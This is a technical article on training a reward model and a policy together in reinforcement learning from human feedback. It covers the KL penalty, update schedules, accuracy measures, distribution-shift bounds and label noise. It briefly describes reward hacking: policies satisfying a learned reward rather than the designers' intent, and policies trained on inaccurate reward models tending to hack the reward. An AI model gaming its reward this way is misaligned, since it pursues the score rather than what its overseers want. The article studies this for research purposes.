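# Training a reward model and a policy together in reinforcement learning: how joint learning depends on reward accuracy

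## How a reward model and a policy are trained together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In the classic applications, the reward comes from a fixed rule, such as a video game's scoring system. For many tasks nobody can write such a rule, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to produce the number.

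Joint training means updating the reward model while the agent is still learning from it, using behaviour the agent produces. The reward model determines which behaviour the agent repeats, and the reward model then learns from that behaviour. If it overrates some behaviour, the agent produces more of it, and more of it soon appears in the reward model's training data. How well joint training works therefore depends on how accurate the reward model is, and on which behaviour it is accurate about.

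The agent's rule for acting is its policy, written $\pi$. Given a situation, or state $s$, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action $a$. One run from start to finish is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

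The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. The setup is simpler for a chatbot, where the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and a single reward arrives at the end. The true reward is what the designers want maximised. In experiments, a known function such as a game score, or a larger "gold" model, stands in for it, but in real use it exists only in people's judgement.

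### Why learn a reward at all

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, set the pattern for modern work. It gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which function. A simple rule that roughly captures the intention often produces behaviour that satisfies the rule but not the intention. Practitioners call this reward hacking, and *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) gives it as a main reason for replacing hand-made rewards with human comparisons.

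One alternative is to demonstrate the task and have the agent imitate the demonstrations or infer a reward from them. This fails when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot perform it, as with a robot that has many joints and a very non-human body. Another is to have a person score everything the agent does, but deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and scoring all of it would take too much of people's time. With a reward model, people judge only a small sample of behaviour, under 1% of the agent's interactions in the 2017 experiments, and the model predicts their judgement of the rest. The drawback is that almost every reward the policy receives is a prediction.

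### The loop of 2017

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, mostly in small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, using one for the policy and one for the reward model $\hat r$.

The training loop starts with an untrained policy that acts at random. Clips of its behaviour supply the first comparisons, which make up a quarter of the total in the robotics tasks and number 500 in the Atari games. For each comparison, a person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, calls a tie, or reports that the two can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. Each answer, called a preference label, takes three to five seconds. To choose which pairs to show, the researchers trained three reward models on different resamplings of the labels and picked the pairs on which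 the models' predictions differed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Next comes the fit. A label only records which clip won, while the policy needs a number for every step. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns scores into odds of winning, much as Elo ratings do in chess. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip, and the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

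$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

where $\sigma$ is a clip, $o$ an observation and $a$ an action. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving low probability to what people chose:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{\text{labels}}\Big[\mu\log\hat P+(1-\mu)\log\big(1-\hat P\big)\Big]$$

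Here $\hat P$ is short for the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1, and $\mu$ is 1 if they chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2, and one half for a tie.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 over the first clip and 2 over the second. The model then predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^2)\approx 0.73$. The loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$ if the person picks the first clip and about 1.31 if they pick the second. In the second case, the gradient with respect to the gap between the two totals is nearly three times as large. The prediction depends only on this gap, so totals of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. A learned reward therefore has no fixed zero, and the researchers normalised it before use. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps every prediction at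 0.95. Without this assumption, one careless click on an easy pair could badly distort the fit.

The policy then trains on $\hat r$ as if it were an ordinary reward. Because this reward keeps changing, the researchers chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust action probabilities directly and had worked with shifting rewards before. In the robotics tasks they also tuned the bonus for varied behaviour, because the algorithm might otherwise have stopped exploring too early. Acting, labelling and fitting run at the same time, with new clips from the improved policy going to the labellers, labels to the reward model, and updated reward parameters back to the policy. Labels arrive quickly at first and more slowly later, so that the reward model is decent from the start and can still adapt when the policy reaches new situations.

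Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy together on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the agent and using it only to evaluate the results. With 700 human labels per robotics task, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 labels from a simulated judge that always picked the clip with more true reward, the policies did slightly better than ones trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave earlier credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. The Atari games were harder, and results varied with 5,500 human labels per game. The method beat training on the true reward in the racing game Enduro, where labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car, but failed to get past the first level of Qbert.

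The team also taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent playing the driving game Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. A variant that gathered all its labels at the start of training did poorly.

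These results made the method credible, but the evidence from human labels is limited by later standards. Each curve based on real human labels shows a single run, and the authors did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks and all the new behaviours. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a later benchmark with simulated judges, in which this method and a successor did well only when the judge made no mistakes.

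### Language models and the KL penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to text. Here the policy does not begin at random. It begins as a copy of a pretrained language model, the reference policy $\rho$, which already writes fluently. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one score $r(x,y)$. The policy then trains on a modified reward:

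$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The second term charges the policy for giving a response more probability than the reference policy did. If training has made some response ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta=0.1$ the response loses 0.23 of its reward. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\rho$, a measure of how far the policy has moved, in units called nats. Training thus maximises

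$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$$

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the responses varied, preserves coherence when labellers judge only style, and keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The last reason directly concerns accuracy, because a reward model fitted to the reference policy's text cannot be assumed to score other text accurately.

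OpenAI used the same penalty, applied token by token, to train InstructGPT, the instruction-following model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI first trained a model to imitate human demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to human rankings, and finally optimised the policy against that reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats these three steps as the canonical early recipe.

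### When the reward model changes

The 2017 loop updated its reward model continuously. Most systems for language models have updated theirs less often, and the update schedule determines how outdated the reward model can become as the policy changes.

The simplest choice is to fit the reward model once and then freeze it. This makes the engineering much easier because all labels are collected before the policy starts to train. But as the policy trains, its behaviour drifts steadily away from the behaviour the reward model learned from. InstructGPT came close to this approach. Its method allows both models to be retrained repeatedly on comparisons from the current best policy, but most of the comparisons came from models that had only imitated demonstrations.

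Retraining between rounds shortens that distance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new labels with the old, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. They expected the better policy to produce high-quality responses, which were scarce in the first dataset. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both this project and Meta's Llama 2 worked in roughly weekly rounds. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that this is expensive because every round needs new human labour.

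To check that the gain did not come just from more data, the Anthropic team compared two runs with identical settings and equally large datasets. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. The other used about 15,000 from each of three sources: the original collection, a batch in which the reward model had picked the best of several responses, and the later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data. Because that data combined all three sources, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the later rounds alone.

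Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model before the first episode and retrained it 19 times during a single policy run as labels came in, starting each time from the reference model with a new final layer. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a frozen reward model 71% of the time. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, the two policies performed equally well. They suggest that the style tasks needed very little data.

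In systems with the most frequent updates, the reward model changes at every step or nearly every step. The 2017 Atari system processed about one label for every ten steps of the policy. Adversarial imitation, which rewards behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from an expert's, also updates its reward throughout training. Recent work on language models has returned to this pattern. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a system that, in each iteration, refits the reward model on fresh samples with human critiques and then scores the samples from which the policy learns. In *EvoLM* (2026), the policy trains for a set number of steps against a fixed generator of grading criteria, and then the generator trains for the same number of steps on pairs built from the policy's outputs. *SPARK* (2025) uses a single network as both the policy and the reward model.

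When an agent learns from stored experience, each update to the reward model leaves the stored rewards out of date. PEBBLE, a method from 2021, recomputes all of them after each update, and Abdelkareem and colleagues consider the computation this requires its main limitation. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observe that updating the reward model too often wastes information in the labels, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

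### Why the two problems do not come apart

When a reward model and a policy are trained together, the policy generates the reward model's training data and is itself trained on the rewards that model predicts. This differs from ordinary supervised learning, in which the dataset does not depend on the model being fitted.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective has an exact form:

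$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, which the reference policy produces equally often. People prefer A, but the reward model mistakenly scores B higher by 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the fully trained policy produces B $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as often as A. Before training, half of all randomly drawn pairs compare A with B, and people's preferences on those pairs could reveal the mistake. After training, only about one pair in 75 compares A with B. Nearly all the others compare B with B, and because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on score differences, they provide no evidence that B's score is too high.

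Real policies seldom reach this optimum, and engineers can keep old data in the training set. The Anthropic team worried about this loss of variety and had crowdworkers talk to policy snapshots from several stages of training. Still, feedback data tends to lose variety. Casper and colleagues warn that behaviour with overestimated reward gradually fills the data, while behaviour with underestimated reward disappears from it. They class the problem as tractable, meaning that better technique could address it without abandoning the method.

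Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, wrote the dependence into the mathematics. Let $\nu$ be the parameters of the reward model and $\theta^*(\nu)$ the parameters of the best policy for that reward. The reward model should then fit labels on pairs of trajectories $\tau$ that this very policy produces:

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}}\big[U_\nu(\tau_0,\tau_1)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(\nu)=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\nu(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

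Here $U_\nu$ is the log-probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice, the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. The parameters $\nu$ now appear twice, inside $U_\nu$ and in the distribution of the data, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\nu\,\mathbb{E}[U_\nu]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\nu U_\nu\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[U_\nu\,\nabla_\nu\log p(\tau_0,\tau_1;\theta^*(\nu))\big]$$

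The first part is the usual supervised fit. The second part accounts for how changing the reward changes the policy, and therefore the pairs that people will see. The standard loop leaves out this second part and treats each batch of pairs as given.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that including the missing part cut the samples needed on simulated robotics tasks by up to 63%. This part takes a lot of computation because it involves estimating how the best policy would respond to each small change in the reward. Their analysis also assumes that each reward has a single best policy. In principle, a reward model can score well on the objective by steering the policy towards pairs whose labels are easy to predict, rather than by learning what people want.

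### Three methods that look similar

Many reinforcement learning systems train a second network alongside the policy without learning a reward. In actor-critic methods, this network is the critic, which estimates the return that the current policy can expect from a given state. The learning algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The critic changes as the policy changes, and its errors can be measured against the rewards received. A reward model produces those rewards, so checking its accuracy requires other evidence. Systems often contain both a critic and a reward model. InstructGPT's value function started as a copy of its reward model and then learned to predict the rewards that the original supplied.

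Another related method is to add a learned bonus to a known reward. A curiosity bonus, for example, rewards the agent for reaching states that a predictor scores as unfamiliar. The bonus changes during training, but the agent still receives the known reward, and it earns less of that reward if it pursues a misleading bonus. An agent whose whole reward is learned has no known reward to limit the effect of such errors.

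"Co-training" is the name of an older classification technique. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, used it to classify university web pages with few labelled examples. They trained one classifier on the words of each page and another on the words of the links pointing to it, then used each classifier's predictions on unlabelled pages as training data for the other. Their theory assumes that either set of words is enough to determine a page's class and that the two sets are independent among pages of the same class. Song, Lanka and colleagues (2019), in *Co-training for Policy Learning*, extended the technique to two policies that use different representations of the same problem and exchange demonstrations when one does better under a known reward.

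A reward model and a policy are not as independent as the classifiers in the 1998 study. In Ziegler and colleagues' system, both started from the same pretrained network, so both could inherit its blind spots. A policy also writes new examples each time the reward model changes, whereas the web pages in that study stayed the same whatever the classifiers predicted.

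## What it means for a learned reward to be accurate

Researchers call a reward model accurate in at least four senses: it ranks behaviour correctly, its probabilities match real frequencies, its scores are close to the true reward, or training on it produces a good policy. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, and how well it does also depends on whose behaviour it is scoring.

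### Four measures of accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the usual measure for language models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the share of response pairs that the learned reward $\hat r$ puts in the same order as the true reward $r^*$:

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(\hat r)=\Pr_{(y,y')\sim D}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

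The subscript $D$ stands for the source of the pairs. Accuracy is on-policy if the current policy generated the pairs, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere, such as a fixed benchmark. During training the reward model scores only the policy's responses, so accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading when those responses look different from the benchmark's.

A reward model that outputs probabilities is calibrated if they match how often answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It is computed by grouping predictions into bins and averaging the gap between each bin's average prediction and its actual frequency of correct answers, weighted by bin size. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful reward. If 40% of all answers are correct, a model that scores every answer 0.4 has a calibration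 error of zero but gives the policy nothing to learn from.

Average error compares the learned and true reward scores directly. Its common form is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the two over some set of behaviour.

Regret is the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. Write $J^*$ for expected true reward, $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ for the best policy under the learned reward. Then

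$$\text{regret}(\hat r)=J^*(\pi^*)-J^*(\hat\pi)$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the policy learns to give whichever response the reward model scores highest. Four hypothetical reward models would compare as follows.

| Reward model | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Root-mean-square error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
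| Everything 0.3 too low | 0.6, 0.5, −0.2 | 3 of 3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A and B swapped | 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| B and C swapped | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | 2 of 3 | 0.57 | 0 |
| C overscored | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 | 1 of 3 | 0.52 | 0.8 |

Swapping the scores of B and C produces the largest average error in the table, but the policy loses no reward because it still gives A. When C is overscored, the average error is slightly smaller, but the policy loses almost all the available reward.

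Designers care most about regret, but measuring it requires training a policy and evaluating it against the true reward. Measuring average error also requires numerical values of the true reward. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that preference labels typically do not reveal these values. Pairwise accuracy needs only comparisons, which helps explain why most benchmarks report it.

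### Changes that leave the best policy unchanged

A policy optimized against a reward model can have zero regret even if the model differs from the true reward everywhere. Comparisons determine a reward only up to an added constant, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for language models this constant, $c(x)$, may vary from prompt to prompt. Adding it does not affect the best policy, even with a KL penalty, because it multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. To remove the ambiguity, the work subtracts the value of a fixed calibration policy from each policy's value, so the constant cancels.

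Multiplying every reward by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged if there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and the policy moves further from the reference.

Other changes that preserve the order of rewards are safe only in limited cases. If the policy gives one response and receives one reward, with no penalty, any such change leaves the best response with the highest reward. In tasks with many steps, the rewards are added together, and such a change can reverse the order of the totals. For example, a run that earns rewards of 2 and 2 has a higher total than a run that earns 0 and 3 (4 versus 3), but squaring each reward gives the second run the higher total (9 versus 8).

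Tasks with many steps do allow one extra kind of change. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero wherever a run ends, and add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The total reward for every run from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Engineers use such additions, known as potential-based shaping, to reward progress earlier.

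Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best if the task can end early. A bonus of 1 per step, for example, favours longer runs whatever happens in them. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal the bonus, because it raises both clips' total rewards equally.

### How training error grows as the policy moves

Engineers can estimate a reward model's error on the data that trained it. The policy then moves to other behaviour, and Tang and colleagues bound how much worse the error can become. Let $D$ be the distribution of behaviour in the reward model's training data, $D_\pi$ the distribution the policy produces, and $e=\hat r-r^*$ the error. Let $w=D_\pi/D$ be the number of times more often a behaviour occurs under the policy than in the training data. Averaging $e$ over the policy's behaviour is the same as averaging $w\,e$ over the training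 data, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_{D}[w\,e]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[e^2]}=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\|D)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[e^2]}$$

The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The last step uses the definition of the chi-square divergence, $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_D[(w-1)^2]$, which equals $\mathbb{E}_D[w^2]-1$ because $w$ averages 1 over the training data. The average error on the policy's behaviour is therefore at most the root-mean-square training error times the square root of one plus the divergence.

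With a training error of 0.1 and a divergence of 99, the bound is $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1.0$. If rewards run from 0 to 1, this bound allows any possible average error. The average error can also reach the bound. Suppose the reward model overscores one kind of answer by 1 and scores everything else perfectly, and this kind makes up 1% of the training data. The training error is then $\sqrt{0.01\times1^2}=0.1$. A policy that gives only this kind of answer produces it 100 times as often as it appears in the training data, so the divergence is 99 and the average error is 1.0.

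One plus the chi-square divergence is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the KL divergence that engineers monitor during training, so the factor multiplying the training error is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the reward model learned from the reference policy's responses to the same prompts, this factor is at least about 10 once the policy's KL divergence from the reference reaches 4.6 nats. A training error of 0.1 then guarantees nothing on a 0-to-1 scale.

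The bound holds only if the training data contains, at some frequency, everything the policy produces. Otherwise, the divergence is infinite. New prompts or new responses can cause this, and Tang and colleagues split the factor into one part for each. Joint training reduces the divergence by adding the policy's behaviour to the training data, which brings $D$ closer to $D_\pi$. It does not automatically reduce the training error, which depends on the labels and on how well the reward model fits them.

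The learned policy $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as the best policy $\pi^*$ on the learned reward, by definition. So if $\hat\pi$ is worse under the true reward, the learned reward must be too low for $\pi^*$, too high for $\hat\pi$, or both, and the regret is at most the sum of these two errors. To guarantee low regret, the training data has to cover the behaviour of both policies.

Low training error alone does not guarantee low regret. Suppose 99% of the answers in a dataset are worth 0.9 and scored correctly, while 1% are worth 0 but scored 1. The root-mean-square training error is 0.1. A policy that maximises the learned reward gives only the worthless answers, so its regret is 0.9. Making those answers rarer can bring the training error arbitrarily close to zero without changing the regret. If they make up 0.01% of the data, for example, the training error is 0.01 and the regret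 is still 0.9.

A KL penalty would limit the damage here. If $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy matches the dataset with 1% bad answers, the share of bad answers grows only to 2.7%, because they outscore the good ones by just 0.1. This protection weakens quickly as the gap in scores grows.

### Overscoring and underscoring

The best policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\rho$ is the reference policy. Suppose all responses to a prompt have a true reward of 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reward model scores every response correctly except one, which has a probability of 1% under the reference policy.

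If the model overscores this answer by 1, the answer's weight rises from 0.01 to $0.01\times e^{10}\approx220$, while the other answers' weights total 0.99, so it ends with about 99.6% of the probability. If the model underscores it by 1, its weight falls to almost nothing and it loses at most its 1%. Both mistakes give a training error of 0.1 on the reference policy's answers. After training, the average error on the policy's own answers is about 0.996 with overscoring and close to zero with underscoring.

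All the answers in this example are equally good, so the policy becomes less varied without losing true reward. If the favoured answer were truly worth −1 and the reward model still scored it 1, training would produce the same policy, but the expected true reward would fall from −0.01 to about −0.996.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a related asymmetry for best-of-N selection, in which a system draws $N$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Their reward model only accepts or rejects. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct and $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers that the model accepts. If it accepts all correct answers, the chance of ending with a correct one approaches

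$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

as $N$ grows. With half the answers correct and a fifth of the wrong ones accepted, the limit is $0.5/0.6$, or 83%, and further sampling does not raise it. If the model instead rejects a fifth of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the chance approaches 100%. The missed answers only mean that the system needs more samples.

Agrawal and colleagues studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and found that several of them lean in the harmful direction. One based on the language model Qwen accepted 95% of correct steps on a benchmark but rejected only 31% of incorrect ones. They trace the lean to the training data. In PRM800K, a dataset of solutions with labels on each step, 73% of the steps are correct although only 14% of the full solutions are. The lean is not universal, since another model in their comparison, GenPRM-7B, accepted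 52% of correct steps and rejected 74% of incorrect ones.

The asymmetry depends on there being other good answers. Underscoring one good answer among many lowers the policy's true reward only slightly, but underscoring the only good answer lowers it greatly. Suppose one answer is truly worth 1, has a reference probability of 1%, and competes with answers worth 0. If the reward model scores it correctly, its probability rises to 99.6%. If the reward model underscores it by 1, its probability stays at 1%, and the policy earns an average true reward of 0.01 instead of 0.996.

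### When an accurate ranking teaches slowly

Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so it matters how quickly a reward moves the policy, as well as which policy it would eventually produce. Razin and colleagues found that this speed depends partly on what they call reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the responses that the current policy gives to a prompt. This variance, which pairwise accuracy does not measure, is large when the reward model gives clearly different rewards to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

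The size of the gap between two responses' scores affects how fast a policy learns, even when their ranking stays the same. Suppose the policy gives response A with probability $p$ and response B otherwise, and let $g$ be the gap between their scores. The gradient that pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring response is proportional to $p(1-p)\,g$, and the reward variance is $p(1-p)\,g^2$. A reward model with a gap of 0.01 ranks the pair as well as one with a gap of 1, but its gradient is 100 times smaller. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this lower bound by ten.

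Their experiments used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of the true reward. They trained five reward models on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy (100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%). The policy was Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. For the remaining prompts, the pairs came from the dataset's existing responses. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking of every response but moved the scores closer together, so it had perfect accuracy and low variance. The team put all rewards on the same scale, because multiplying rewards by a constant would otherwise change the variance. They then trained the policy on each reward for six passes through the prompts, in three separate runs.

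| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
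| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Of the five trained models, the one trained without on-policy pairs had the best off-policy accuracy, 76.2%, and the worst on-policy accuracy, 58.7%, not far above guessing. A benchmark made of off-policy pairs would have ranked it first. Razin and colleagues report that policies trained with reward models of this kind learned poorly and tended to hack the reward. The reward model used in Cooper, a joint-training method described later, also scored well on a benchmark but failed when it was frozen.

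The reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but scored them close together raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly, so they do not show that accuracy is harmful. The researchers note that the relationship can differ with other reward models.

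Accuracy mattered more as training went on. In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward could beat training on ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM provided the true reward used to judge the results. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward than under ArmoRM, and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy.

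Another experiment used four publicly available reward models and several starting policies. Which reward model raised the true reward most depended on the starting policy. Higher variance speeds up learning of the learned reward, whether or not that reward is accurate. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the learned reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best true reward.

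Because variance depends on the policy, a reward model can be effective at one stage of training and ineffective at another. A model that gives a high score only to one excellent answer is useful to a policy that already gives that answer sometimes, but almost useless to one that practically never does. The experiments used frozen reward models, so they do not show whether updating the reward during training keeps its variance high.

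### How wrong labels reach the policy

Much of a reward model's error comes from its labels. If judges prefer clip 1 with probability $P$ but mistakenly pick the other clip from the one they prefer with probability $\varepsilon$, then labels favour clip 1 with probability $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)P$. With $P=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 0.82. Random mistakes therefore shrink the apparent gap between two clips without reversing it, and with enough labels on each pair, the majority would still favour the better clip. In practice, most pairs get only one label, and a neural network can memorise the wrong ones.

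*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the benchmark with simulated judges mentioned earlier, covers two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The judges compare clips by true reward, each with a different flaw. One flips 10% of its answers, another chooses randomly according to the Bradley-Terry model, and others skip pairs of poor clips, call close pairs equal, or give more weight to the end of a clip. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method often did poorly with the two judges that could give wrong labels. On the harder walking task, judges that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than one that always picked a winner. The 2017 precaution of assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time brought only marginal gains.

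Real labels probably contain at least as many mistakes. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that human labellers typically disagree about 25% of the time. If two labellers err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 15% of the time. In the same paper, some existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets as the error rate rose from 0 to 20%.

Judges also err more often when two options are close in quality. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models this by dividing the difference in true return by a temperature before the judge chooses. If judges label a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers their accuracy on that pair to 75%. In a small grid-world task, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 did not change the policy's true return, but doubling it lowered the return.

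Xue, An and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* that when the reward model changes during training, inconsistent labels also make the learned reward fluctuate from one update to the next, and that policy training amplifies the fluctuations, sometimes until the policy collapses. They trained policies on labels from 100 simulated annotators, who flipped between 0 and 20% of their answers and differed in how short-sighted they were. To reduce the fluctuations, they tied the reward model's internal representation to a fixed distribution, which improved on PEBBLE across their tasks.

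Another approach is to find the wrong labels. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with a filter that relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If the reward model's loss on trustworthy labels never exceeds 0.2, it gives the right answer a probability of at least $e^{-0.2}\approx0.82$, so a flipped label has a loss of at least $-\ln 0.18\approx1.71$. RIME discards labels whose loss is above a threshold of this kind and reverses those above a second, higher threshold. Because new behaviour from a changing policy also raises the loss on correct labels, the filter starts lenient and tightens during training. On six simulated tasks, RIME outperformed existing methods when labels were noisy.

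The filter checks labels against the reward model's predictions, so it can reject correct labels and keep wrong ones. If the model is confidently wrong, a correct label produces a large loss, and the filter may discard or even reverse the label that would have exposed the mistake. The filter also misses labeling mistakes that cluster on close pairs, because when the model gives each clip a probability of about 50%, either label produces a loss of about 0.69, well below 1.71.

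Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on these less random mistakes. Their simulated judges flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, erring more often on similar clips, on clips that differed in the force of the robot's movements, or on pairs about which the reward model was least certain. In some settings RIME did much worse than with uniformly random mistakes, and in most settings methods with no filter did better than RIME. On one walking task, however, mistakes tied to the force of movement did less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues also found that language models, now commonly used as judges, make mistakes that depend on features of the behaviour.

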